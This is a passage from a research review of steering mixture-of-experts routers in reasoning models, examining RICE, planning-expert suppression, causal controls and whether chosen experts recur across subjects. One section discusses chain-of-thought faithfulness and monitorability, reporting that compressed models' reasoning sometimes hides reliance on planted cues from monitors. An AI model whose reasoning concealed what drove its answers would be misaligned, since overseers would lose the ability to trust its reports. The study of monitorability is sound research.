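On all 500 MATH500 problems, however, steering raised the same model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. If it had also raised accuracy by 13 points on the first 100 problems in that run, it would have had to lower accuracy by almost three points on the other 400. A difference in the set-up more likely explains the gap. In the main experiment, the model had up to 16,384 tokens for thinking and another 4,096 for the answer. The cut test had a single limit of 16,384 tokens for both, so a model that kept checking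 until it ran out may never have given its final answer. Suppressing planning would then have helped by getting the model to stop in time. This is a guess, which could be tested by counting the unfinished answers. Until then, 0.4 points is the better estimate of how much steering improves this model's accuracy on MATH500.

### Regenerating the next plan

The cut test shows where the effect occurs but not what the model does differently. To find that out, the researchers identified 314 places in Qwen3.6's unmodified responses where the model had already reached a first answer and was about to begin a new stage of reasoning. They went back about 16 tokens from each place and had the model write the next 170 or so again, once normally and once with planning experts suppressed, using the same random seed. They then used keywords to classify the first planning sentence in each version as wrapping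 up or trying a new approach.

| Planning experts | Wrap up | New angle | Thinking ends within about 170 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23 | 23 | 5% |
| Suppressed throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Suppressed briefly, then released | 43 | 21 | 6% |

At one of these points, the model had found that x = 3, 5 and 7 solved an equation and had confirmed it by multiplying out the factors. The unmodified model went on to refine its explanation of a substitution. With its planning experts suppressed, the model wrote "Conclusion" and listed the three roots.

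The shift from 23 against 23 to 68 against 11 is large, and the shared starting text and seed make the comparison fair. But the keywords classified the plans at only 46 of the 314 places in the unmodified runs and 79 in the suppressed runs. The share of runs that stop thinking, which does not depend on these keywords, more than tripled.

Briefly suppressing the planning experts only postponed the checking. In one example, the researchers suppressed them for 100 tokens after the model had verified the answer (−2, 1). During those tokens, the model confirmed that it had answered the question and wrote "Done". When the suppression ended, it started double-checking, with the same test of a repeated root that the unmodified model had begun 100 tokens earlier. The suppression therefore has to last until the model closes its reasoning.

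### Boosting experts did not reliably raise accuracy

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also tried boosting the experts associated with a kind of step, but this did not reliably improve accuracy. They conclude that editing the router controls how much a model computes but does not make it reason better. In the cut test, steering barely changed how the model reached its first answer, which supports this conclusion.

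This is a reason to expect less from amplifying experts, which is RICE's approach. It agrees with RICE's own sampled results, in which pass@1 hardly changed. But it doesn't test RICE directly, because forcing an expert in gives it far less weight than RICE's multiplier of 64 usually does. The two methods also choose different experts, and the largest model in the 2026 experiments, gpt-oss-120b, is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

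### Whether the shorter text is still a faithful record

People read a model's reasoning partly to learn how it reached its answer. No published test appears to show whether they can still learn this from reasoning shortened by editing a router. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng measured tokens and accuracy. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that research on shortening reasoning seldom measures anything else.

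The closest evidence comes from models trained to be brief. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with three methods that encourage short reasoning. In 11 of 15 settings, reading a model's reasoning helped other models predict its answers to similar questions less than it had before training, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. The researchers also planted misleading cues in questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the cue had changed the answer. Monitors mostly still could, but heavy compression made this harder on medical questions. When Qwen3-8B followed the cue, its reasoning appeared to ignore the cue 40% of the time after training with the tightest length budget, up from 6%.

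Luc Feron and a co-author report the opposite trend in *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*. Their small models acknowledged relying on a planted hint more often after training with a length penalty. The two studies used different hints and definitions of faithfulness, and both changed the models' parameters, whereas router steering leaves them unchanged.

Losing the re-checks may matter little for this purpose, since they rarely change the answer. But suppressing planning also pushes the model to wrap up whether or not the doubts raised in its reasoning are settled. A reader who sees a confident ending then cannot tell whether the model finished checking or the steering cut it short. The planted-cue test would work just as well on a steered model. The first settings to test would be those that cut tokens by more than 60%, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the largest losses where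 training had shortened the reasoning most.

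## Checking that the chosen experts cause the effect

RICE and the reasoning-step method both choose experts by where in the text the router uses them. This shows when an expert runs but not what it contributes. An expert could run at every opening thinking tag without influencing the thinking that follows.

The router's design makes such coincidences likely. It computes each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* proves this and confirms it in five models. The opening tag is the same token in every problem, so mostly the same experts would probably run on it, regardless of what those experts do.

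A selected expert may also contribute little, because its output can be close to zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They measure an expert's activity by multiplying its gate weight by the length of its output vector. By this measure, an expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2 contributes 0.6, and one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 12 contributes 1.2, but RICE counts both selections equally.

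Amplifying an expert and checking how the answers change is a better test, but it still needs comparisons, because multiplying any expert's gate weight by 64 disturbs the model.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random experts with the same edit | Any disturbance of this kind has the effect |
| Experts that run equally often | The edit works only because it acts on more tokens |
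| Experts with equally large outputs | The edit works only because it changes the hidden state more |
| Another expert at the same gate weight | Any expert with that much weight has the effect |
| Removal of the chosen experts | The experts matter only when an edit forces them to |

### Random experts

Wang and colleagues ran only the first of these comparisons, with one random pair of experts in DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems the model solved with each pair. It solved 22 without any edit.

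| Multiplier | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking experts | 21 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| Random pair | 21 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 19 |

The random pair scored between 63.3% and 76.7%. With multipliers up to 128, the thinking experts scored higher than the random pair at six settings and the same at one, solving 2.7 more problems on average. This is evidence that the choice of experts matters.

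This is weak evidence, however, because there was only one random pair. If the ranking by thinking markers were worthless, the top two experts would be just another random pair, with an even chance of beating the first. With 19 random pairs, the chance of beating them all would be one in 20. The runs at different multipliers don't replace extra pairs, since they all involve the same two experts and the same problems.

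The random pair may also have received a weaker edit. At a multiplier of 512, the thinking experts lowered the model's score to 14 problems, but the random pair lowered it only to 19. Perhaps the router selects the random experts less often or gives them less weight. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the random experts ran, their weights or their layers. They also did not test the random pair with sampled answers, where RICE's gain almost disappeared.

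Wang, Fayyaz and Peng make a stronger comparison. For each of their 16 combinations of model and test, they applied the same edit to a random set of experts of the same size, for example forcing out 200 random experts instead of 200 planning experts. Editing the chosen experts shortened the output in all 16 combinations, while editing random experts lengthened it in 14 and often lowered accuracy.

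These random sets were also not matched for frequency, and the router may use planning experts more than average, so suppressing those experts may have disturbed it more. But a stronger disturbance is unlikely to explain why answers got shorter, because suppressing random experts made them longer. Suppressing experts for reflection, restatement or execution, which the researchers had chosen with the same score, did not shorten answers either.

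The researchers picked the planning sets partly for their results on development problems, but they did not search for random sets in the same way. Such a search might find random sets that also shorten answers. Running it would show how much of the reduction in length depends on the experts' association with planning.

### Expert identity and gate weight

The most thorough controls come from a study of topics and formats, not reasoning. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether forcing Qwen3-30B-A3B to use the experts for a topic would make it write about that topic. To find the experts for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and chose the expert in each layer that most often received the highest weight. Their "religion expert" is therefore 16 experts, one in each of layers 16 to 31.

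They built this path from Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones, so the model could not raise the score by repeating the words used to define the path. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", full steering made religion words 7.1 times as probable as steering along a random path did. For a second list of religion words, not used to build the path, the ratio was 12.4. The religion path also scored higher than all 30 random paths tested, which would happen about once in 31 times if it were no different from them.

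Full steering gives the target expert about 96% of the gate weight, far more than the 42% an expert usually has when the router ranks it first. To separate the effect of the chosen expert from the effect of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced in either the religion expert or a random expert at a range of weights. Religion words became more probable as the religion expert's weight increased, but with the random expert their probability stayed at or below its normal level.

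The table gives the main comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers report them. The model rescales the weights after the edit, so the target's final weight is higher than the value the researchers set.

| Weight set (weight after rescaling) | Compared with | Religion words | Held-out religion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (0.55) | Unsteered model | 3.45 times (1.44 to 9.82) | 2.91 times (0.76 to 5.52) |
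| 0.42 (0.55) | Random path | 3.91 times | – |
| 0.125 (0.27) | Unsteered model | 0.95 times (0.49 to 1.81) | – |
| Full steering | Experts that run equally often | 3.7 times | 7.4 times |
| Full steering | Experts with equally large outputs | 6.6 times | 1.5 times |

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the choice of expert determines the direction of the effect and its weight determines the size. The results on the main word list support this. The religion expert more than tripled the probability of religion words at a weight of 0.42, but the effect vanished at 0.125, the weight each of the eight selected experts would get if they shared equally.

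The evidence from the held-out words is weaker. The result at 0.42 is not statistically significant, and the chosen experts made these words only 1.5 times as probable as experts with equally large outputs did. If that comparison used the same prompts as the random-path comparison, the size-matched experts made the held-out words about eight times as probable as a random path did (12.4 / 1.5). Output size could then account for much of the rise on that list. The researchers ran the matched experts only at full steering, so there is no matched comparison at a realistic weight.

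For RICE, the dependence on weight matters most. RICE multiplies an expert's weight by 64, which raises an equal starting share far above 0.42, with or without renormalisation. If thinking experts behave in the same way, RICE shows their effect when they dominate a layer, not their effect in ordinary reasoning. This is conjecture, because nobody has measured a thinking expert's effect across a range of weights.

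Athmaram and colleagues also give direct evidence that co-occurrence is a poor guide to control. They built paths for nine topics in the same way, but only the religion and money paths steered the model strongly. The law path steered it weakly, and the paths for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not steer it reliably. Some paths pushed the model towards another topic. The nature path made nature words less probable and religion words more probable, and the law path raised the probability of religion words about as much as that of law words. An expert chosen because it co-occurs with thinking markers could also push the model towards something other than thinking.

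### Removing an expert

Forcing an expert to be active shows what it can do. To test whether the model normally depends on that expert, researchers have to disable it when the router would have selected it.

Athmaram and colleagues tried this with 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts for religion and 64 for clock times. They removed one target expert from one layer and compared the result with removing a matched expert from outside the path. On the 42 religion prompts where they could match the experts' output size, removing the target lowered the probability of religion words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing the other expert. The confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.43 points to a rise of 0.24, so they found no reliable selective effect. The clock-time prompts were a poor test of changes in probability because the unedited model already gave the right kind of token 99.98% of the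 time.

The researchers suggest that the model may compensate for a missing expert. This is plausible given what Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) report in *MoE Lens*. When they kept only the highest-weighted of the six experts that an earlier DeepSeek model's router selects, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only about 5%. If a model can lose most of its selected experts with so little effect, losing one in a single layer may make almost no measurable difference. Removing the whole religion path would be a fairer test, but Athmaram and colleagues leave it to future work.

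In other designs, removing one expert can change a model's output. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built small models of 76 to 84 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts in each layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction. Blocking a single expert cut the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking another cut the probability of place names and related words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

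Blocking random experts had no effect in these models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random one is nearly always idle already. The models also differ too much from Qwen3-30B-A3B to overturn the result found there, since their design encourages each expert to have a single function.

No one appears to have tried removing RICE's experts. Wang and colleagues tested only multipliers of 2 or higher, but the same code could silence the two experts with a multiplier of zero. If these experts control deliberation, silencing them should impair the model's reasoning or shorten it, and the effect should be larger than that of silencing other experts that run equally often. The planning experts have already passed a version of this test, because forcing them out as a group changed what the model planned next.

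### Why a format reaches the text and a topic does not

Athmaram and colleagues found that changing the probabilities does not always change what the model writes. Their clearest success was with the colon. The model sends it through different experts in a clock time than in a Python type annotation, where the colon introduces the kind of value a variable holds. When they gave the model an annotation and forced the colon onto the clock-time path, the model wrote strings of digits instead of a type such as "float". Digits made up 79% of the characters, compared with 9% without steering and 2% with a random path.

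Topics did not carry over in this way. Steering towards money made money words 3.6 times as probable as a random path did, but they made up only about 1% of the written words, no more than with the random path. The religion path also left the text almost unchanged.

The researchers' explanation is that a format reinforces itself. Once the model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes another digit more likely. To test this, they steered only some of the 12 tokens in each output:

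| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| First only | 21% |
| First four | 60% |
| All except the first four | 41% |
| All | 79% |

Steering only four tokens produced most of the full effect, so the model did keep writing digits after the steering stopped. The other half of the explanation, that topic words do not reinforce themselves, is a hypothesis. A religion word might well lead to more of them if the model ever wrote the first. The average probability of religion words rose only from about 0.1% to 0.8% per token, or one religion word in every 120 tokens, so few of the short outputs would have contained one. Inserting a religion word by hand and letting the model continue would show whether the initial steering was too weak or religion words do not reinforce themselves.

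This account might extend to thinking experts, but that is conjecture, and the closest evidence points against it. Reasoning has patterns that resemble a format, and a sentence such as "Let me check again" makes a calculation likely to follow. A brief intervention at the start might therefore shape thousands of later tokens, which would help explain how an edit to two experts could change a whole answer. However, when Wang, Fayyaz and Peng suppressed planning experts for a short stretch and then stopped, the model went back to checking, so the tendency to wrap up did not persist on its own. Amplifying RICE's two experts for only the first few tokens of the reasoning would test whether their effect persists.

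### Whether single experts are specialists

These experiments bear on a wider disagreement about whether each expert has a single job. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One expert, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

The researchers had a language model describe hundreds of experts in three models, using the 20 passages where each expert contributed most. A second language model then used each description to judge which new passages would activate the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers also wrote sentences in which an expert should favour a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". For 30 experts in the small model OLMoE, the expert was usually among the eight in its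 layer that added most to that word's score. This test measures each expert's contribution to the prediction but does not show what would happen without the expert.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach a different conclusion in *RouterInterp*. Using sparse autoencoders, as Olson and colleagues had done with DeepSeek-R1, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They then sorted the features into about 50 themes. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features covered 11.3 themes on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random selection. An expert's work is therefore more coherent than chance, but it still combines many apparently unrelated jobs. The researchers expect a true specialist's features to fall under a single theme. This is a demanding standard, because a subject such as medicine could easily span several themes.

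The two findings may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert from the passages where it contributes most, which could all involve its main task, while Lasy and colleagues count everything that helps predict when it is selected. Neither group tested the other's measure on the same experts, so this is a guess.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that single experts mix unrelated concepts and look for meaning in sequences of experts (paths) instead. They followed about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose highest-weighted experts matched at each layer. The groups were coherent across languages. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Each layer sorts tokens only coarsely, but together the layers make fine distinctions. The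 researchers did not test whether changing a path changes the output, the question Athmaram and colleagues took up.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* is the most sceptical of these studies. Its researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts, which together handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The experts used therefore depended as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

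They also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt do not predict the ones it uses while answering. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b barely affected how well the model predicted prompts, but it did considerable damage on generated answers. This could be a problem for DSMoE, which chooses its experts from questions alone.

| | What the researchers measured | Applies to | Changed the routing? |
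|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Whether a short description predicts an expert's activity | Single experts | No |
| Lasy and colleagues | How many themes an expert's features cover | Single experts | No |
| Ye and colleagues | What tokens on the same path have in common | Sequences across layers | No |
| *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* | How far two texts use the same experts | Sets of experts | Yes, by pruning late layers |
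| Athmaram and colleagues | What the model predicts and writes on a forced path | Mainly sequences across layers | Yes |

None of this rules out RICE's thinking experts, but neither account of what a single expert does fits them well. If Herbst and colleagues are right, an expert tied to the opening tag may do no more than handle that tag. If Lasy and colleagues are right, amplifying an expert wherever it runs also amplifies its unrelated jobs. RICE edits one expert in each of two layers, whereas Athmaram and colleagues needed many layers for a strong effect. Steering only the few experts shared by a topic's Chinese and English words raised the topic's words to 2 to 4 times their level with a random path, compared with 17 to 28 times for the whole middle band. A path built from deliberation tokens, and compared with random and matched paths, would therefore be a better place to look for control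 over thinking than any two experts.

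## Testing whether the same experts recur across samples and subjects

Do and colleagues object that RICE can fail to generalise because thinking experts show "substantial variability across samples or domains". Even an expert that controlled thinking would be of limited use if the method picked a different one for each new set of problems.

They don't test this claim, which appears in their review of earlier work with no experiment cited. Their appendix has heatmaps of expert scores in four models, but these cover only their own subject experts for mathematics, so they can't be used to check how a list changes between subjects. They also ran RICE on four models, where it almost always scored below DSMoE, but they don't list the experts it selected, and its lower scores could have many causes other than an unstable list.

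Do and colleagues say that RICE has to be rerun for every subject and every dataset. Wang and colleagues, however, identified DeepSeek-R1's pair of experts on AIME 2024 and used the same pair for AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

The objection confuses recurrence with transfer. Experts recur if the selection procedure picks the same ones on new problems, and their benefit transfers if steering experts chosen on one set of problems improves the answers to another. An expert that only handles the opening thinking tag as formatting could recur in every subject without improving answers in any of them. Conversely, two experts that do the same job could swap places in the ranking from one sample to the next, even though steering either would have the same effect.

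### The lists for DeepSeek-R1

Wang and colleagues publish the five highest-ranked experts for each subject and for all the problems together:

| | Problems | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30 | (39, 182) | (29, 126) | (14, 114) | (27, 45) | (16, 129) |
| Physics | 86 | (29, 126) | (39, 182) | (36, 53) | (39, 46) | (24, 159) |
| Chemistry | 93 | (7, 197) | (39, 182) | (22, 37) | (29, 106) | (29, 126) |
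| Biology | 19 | (42, 194) | (22, 37) | (37, 241) | (43, 61) | (39, 188) |
| All | 228 | (39, 182) | (29, 126) | (29, 106) | (4, 214) | (50, 120) |

Mathematics and physics have the same top two experts, in reverse order. Chemistry has both in its top five, but RICE amplifies only two experts, so a chemistry edit would use (7, 197) in place of (29, 126). Biology has neither in its top five and shares only (22, 37) with chemistry.

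Two random lists of five from 14,848 experts would share two or more about one time in a million. If the same 464 experts ran at every opening tag and only their order were random, that much overlap would occur about one time in a thousand. The overlap between mathematics, physics and chemistry is therefore very unlikely to be chance, which counts against the strongest version of the objection.

The reason for the overlap is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that mathematics and physics share a way of thinking, probably symbolic manipulation and structured inference. But at the opening tag, the model has processed only the question and has not yet generated any reasoning. The tag is also the same token in every subject, which alone could explain the overlap.

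The lists may differ because the text differs, rather than because the model thinks differently. An expert's nPMI score depends on how often it runs in total, which depends on the text. For example, an expert that also processed gene names would run more often in biology answers and rank lower there, even if it was just as active at the tag.

The biology list is also the most likely to be affected by chance, because biology has only 19 closing tags. An expert of average use would miss all 19 about 55% of the time, and missing every tag adds a full point to its score. It would miss all 86 tags in physics only 7% of the time and all 93 in chemistry 5% of the time. The lists also stop at five experts, so (39, 182) could rank anywhere below fifth in biology.

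### The lists for Qwen3-235B

Wang and colleagues mistakenly print DeepSeek-R1's mathematics list in place of Qwen3-235B's. For Qwen3-235B, the table below instead gives the two experts used in their steering experiments, so the other three places on the list are unknown.

| Rank | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | (70, 47) | (2, 28) | (32, 58) | (2, 28) | (25, 103) |
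| 2nd | (23, 115) | (74, 65) | (26, 30) | (26, 30) | (26, 30) |
| 3rd | – | (4, 44) | (68, 35) | (67, 15) | (82, 29) |
| 4th | – | (25, 103) | (37, 57) | (82, 29) | (67, 15) |
| 5th | – | (7, 36) | (25, 103) | (25, 103) | (37, 57) |

Qwen3-235B's mathematics pair appears in no other column, whereas DeepSeek-R1's also tops the physics column and the combined list. So the objection fits Qwen3-235B much better than DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

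The science lists show the opposite pattern. In Qwen3-235B, biology shares two experts with physics and two with chemistry, and physics and chemistry share one. In DeepSeek-R1, biology shares none with physics and one with chemistry, and physics and chemistry share two. Expert (25, 103) is in all three of Qwen3-235B's science lists, while no expert is in all three of DeepSeek-R1's.

Anyone who wants one edit for every subject could choose a pair of experts from the combined list. In DeepSeek-R1, that list gives the same pair as the mathematics list. In Qwen3-235B, it gives (25, 103) and (26, 30), a pair for which Wang and colleagues report no steering results. Choosing separately for each subject would miss (25, 103), which ranks first overall but only fourth or fifth in each science. Wang and colleagues tested steering in Qwen3-235B only on AIME, so its lists provide some evidence about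 whether experts recur, but none about whether the benefit of steering transfers to other subjects.

### Whether the benefit carries over to science

For DeepSeek-R1, Wang and colleagues tested each subject's experts on every subject, with two experts and a multiplier of 64. The table converts the percentages they report into numbers of correct answers, rounding the few that don't exactly match a whole number.

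| Experts amplified | AIME 2024 (30) | Physics (86) | Chemistry (93) | Biology (19) | All science (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 79 | 46 | 15 | 140 |
| Mathematics or physics | 25 | 77 | 47 | 15 | 139 |
| Chemistry | 24 | 82 | 49 | 13 | 144 |
| Biology | 22 | 80 | 44 | 14 | 138 |

The mathematics experts left science accuracy almost unchanged, with one more correct answer in chemistry and two fewer in physics. Wang and colleagues report that these experts raised average accuracy from 73.4% to 75.6%, but that average gives AIME 2024 the same weight as each of the three sciences. The ten-point gain on AIME 2024 adds 2.5 points to the average, and the sciences together subtract about 0.4. The whole improvement therefore comes from the 30 AIME problems, which they had also used to tune the strength of the edit.

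Counting every question equally also changes which experts rank first. With the chemistry experts, the model answered 168 of 228 questions correctly, compared with 164 with the mathematics experts and 162 when unedited. The chemistry experts come second in the published averages, with 74.1%, because biology has only 19 questions, and two fewer correct answers there lowered the biology score by more than ten points.

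The chemistry experts' net gain of four science questions, with three more correct in physics, three more in chemistry and two fewer in biology, is still too small to establish a benefit. In the most favourable case, only eight answers changed, six for the better and two for the worse. If the edit made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 29% of the time. The model answered each question only once, with greedy decoding, so a repeat on different hardware could shift these totals by several questions.

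If the lists captured how the model thinks about each subject, a subject's own experts should help it most. This happened in chemistry but not in physics or biology. The physics score was highest with the chemistry experts and lowest with the physics experts, and the biology score fell by one question with the biology experts. Wang and colleagues explain the physics result as a possible synergy between physics and chemistry. Noise explains it at least as well, since the physics score was also higher with the biology experts than with the physics experts.

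The subject lists may still have some value, because all of them used the multiplier that suited the mathematics pair. The top chemistry expert is in layer 7, much earlier in the network than layers 29 and 39, and might need a different multiplier. A fair comparison would tune each pair on separate problems from its own subject.

In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues list "cross-domain generalization" among their consistent improvements and name GPQA Diamond as one of the tests. The GPQA results don't show an improvement. They show only that steering with the mathematics experts did no great harm to science, which is useful to know if the edit is left on across subjects. The evidence for transfer within mathematics is also weak, since the gain on AIME 2025 disappeared with sampled decoding.

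### Reasoning-step experts in six datasets

The best evidence that experts can recur across subjects comes from Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, who studied reasoning-step experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ranked the 128 experts in each layer separately for each of six datasets, two in mathematics and four in other subjects.

They then compared the ten highest-ranked experts for the same kind of step in different datasets. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.511 between datasets, equivalent to nearly seven shared experts out of ten. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten were the same in all six datasets.

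Wang, Fayyaz and Peng shuffled the labels within each answer and repeated the ranking to see how much overlap arises by chance. The index fell to 0.202, equivalent to between three and four shared experts. Two sets of ten drawn at random from 128 would share fewer than one on average. The shuffled figure is probably higher because frequently used experts fluctuate more and so reach the top ten more often, regardless of the labels. Shuffling accounts for this, so it is the better comparison.

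The full rankings also agree across datasets. The 128 scores for the same kind of step had an average correlation of 0.729, compared with −0.107 for different kinds. These figures are for layer 12, which the researchers picked because it had the largest gap between the two correlations, so they somewhat overstate the typical gap. Layers 24 and 36 had gaps nearly as large.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tested whether a list of experts from one subject is useful in another, which overlap between lists does not show. They took the top ten experts for one kind of step, such as reflection, in one dataset and counted how often the router selected them in each segment of another. If the experts carry over, reflection segments in the new dataset should have the highest counts. Six source datasets, five targets for each and six kinds of step gave 180 comparisons per layer.

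They scored each comparison by its AUC (area under the curve). Pick one reflection segment and one segment of another kind at random from the new dataset. The AUC is the probability that the reflection segment has the higher count, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In layer 36, the results were:

| Kind of step | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.863 |
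| Conclusion | 0.811 |
| Restatement | 0.745 |
| Execution | 0.631 |
| All six kinds | 0.768 |

The paper doesn't give separate figures for planning and fact. If the overall average weights the six kinds equally, those two must average about 0.78. Planning matters most here because suppressing its experts is what shortened the reasoning.

Execution may transfer worst because it depends most on the subject. Deriving a result means algebra in mathematics and reasoning about cells in biology, while doubting an answer is much the same in both. If this guess is right, the variability objection may be stronger for some kinds of thinking than for others.

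In a separate test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the kind of step from how often each expert ran in four layers. On new answers from the same dataset, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.701. On datasets from other subjects, it reached 0.561, compared with 0.096 for always guessing the most common label. About three-quarters of the advantage over guessing remained when the subject changed. The other quarter was lost to real variability, so the objection is partly right even here.

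### Whether shared wording explains the recurrence

People and models use similar phrases to check their work in every subject. If the router sends "Wait" and "Let me check" to particular experts, those experts will recur across datasets even if they respond only to the words.

To address this, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng repeated the transfer test without the first five tokens of each segment, where markers such as "Hmm, wait" usually appear. The average AUC fell from 0.768 to 0.725, so most of the signal remained. Leaving out transfers between the two mathematics datasets lowered it only slightly, to 0.722. The comparison with the full segments is not exact, because the repeated test excludes segments of five tokens or fewer, some of which contain little more than a marker.

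On mathematics problems, the classifier based on router scores (0.709) also beat one based on the model's input token embeddings (0.624). Position alone was almost useless (0.124), so the router scores don't simply reflect how far the reasoning has progressed.

The researchers do not report how well a classifier based on words alone would transfer from one subject to another. It might do well, because "Let me check again" means the same thing in chemistry as in algebra. Running that comparison on the labels they already have would show how much the experts add beyond the wording. For now, the evidence that the same experts recur is stronger than the evidence that they respond to a sentence's purpose.

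The result also comes from one model with one annotator, and it does not directly concern RICE's experts. Nobody appears to have run both selection methods on the same model to see whether their selections overlap.

### The same operation in different problems

In *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) provide independent evidence from arithmetic. They treated each line of a model's reasoning as a step and sorted the steps by keyword into types such as addition or subtraction, multiplication or division, and setting up the problem. For each step, they listed every expert in a layer that ran on any of the step's tokens. They then measured how much these lists overlapped between steps of the same type from different problems, and between arithmetic steps and steps that explain or restate something.

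The table shows the range of the Jaccard index over four mathematics tests:

| | Experts per layer | Same type, different problems | Arithmetic and other steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 128 | 0.526–0.543 | 0.458–0.502 | 0.040–0.072 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 0.719–0.809 | 0.689–0.755 | 0.018–0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 256 | 0.309–0.342 | 0.236–0.268 | 0.042–0.090 |

Steps of the same type shared more experts than steps of different types in all 12 combinations of model and test, but the gaps are small. Most of the overlap also appears between steps of different types, especially in Phi-3.5-MoE, where an average step uses about 12 of the 16 experts in a layer. Tsao and colleagues report p-values of 10⁻¹⁶³ or less, but these overstate the evidence because they compare each step with many others, so the pairs are not independent.

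The researchers conclude that the router encodes the operation regardless of the problem's content. Similar wording could also explain the result, and this is a more serious concern here than in the work on reasoning steps because they defined the types by keywords. Their closest match in Gemma-4 is between "Divide both sides by 2 to solve for x" and the same sentence with 3 and n in place of 2 and x. Any router that responds to words would route these two sentences alike. All four tests are also mathematical, so the study addresses whether experts recur across samples, but not across subjects.

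Tsao and colleagues also described each expert in Qwen3.5-35B by the types of step it ran on and how far into the reasoning it ran, and found an average similarity of about 0.91 out of 1 between two experts in the same layer. They argue that many of the 256 experts are near-duplicates, so the router may send the same operation to different experts in different problems. If so, a list of thinking experts could vary between samples without any change in what the chosen experts do.

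The descriptions use only four types of step and ten positions, so experts with quite different functions could look alike. Removing experts tests more directly whether they are redundant. When Tsao and colleagues blocked about a tenth of all the experts, choosing ones they judged redundant, accuracy on school-level word problems fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%. It fell to 75.7% when they blocked a fifth. Some of the experts had adequate substitutes, but the model still needed some of those that looked redundant.

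This could matter for RICE because DeepSeek-R1 also has 256 experts per layer. It would be less of a problem if each expert has a narrow and distinct function, as Herbst and colleagues argue. The model should then use the same experts each time for a step that occurs in every subject, such as starting a new round of checking.

### Choosing on mathematics and steering on cryptography

The experiments above show that reasoning-step experts recur, but not that steering them works in a new subject. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tested this with AICrypto, one of their four benchmarks. They used mathematics problems to choose the expert sets, then applied them to cryptography questions without further adjustment.

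All four models had a larger percentage reduction in tokens on cryptography than on MATH500, and their accuracy on the cryptography questions did not fall. This is better evidence of transfer than RICE provides for any subject, because the reductions were large and appeared in every model.

However, cryptography is close to mathematics and uses much of the same algebra and number theory. The savings may be larger there only because the models re-checked their answers more. A harder test would use planning experts chosen on mathematics for questions in law or medicine. Choosing a second set on cryptography itself would also help. The difference in results between the two sets would measure what a user loses by not choosing again for each subject, which is the practical drawback that Do and colleagues attribute to RICE.

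### How to test thinking experts

No one appears to have selected thinking experts repeatedly on different samples of problems and reported how often the same ones recurred. Anyone who still has the routing records could do this with little computation and without running the model again. RICE uses only four counts for each expert and problem, which are the expert's total uses and its uses at each of the three markers. For DeepSeek-R1 and the 228 problems in the table, that is about 13.5 million numbers.

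1. Draw 30 problems at random from the 30 in AIME 2024, allowing repeats, and rank the experts again. Do this 1,000 times and record how often (39, 182) and (29, 126) are in the top two.
2. Do the same for each science. Publish the full rankings and the scores, so that a reader can tell a narrow miss from a real absence.
3. Compare subjects using equal numbers of problems. If two random sets of 19 physics questions disagree as much as physics and biology do, the biology list is no evidence of a difference between subjects.
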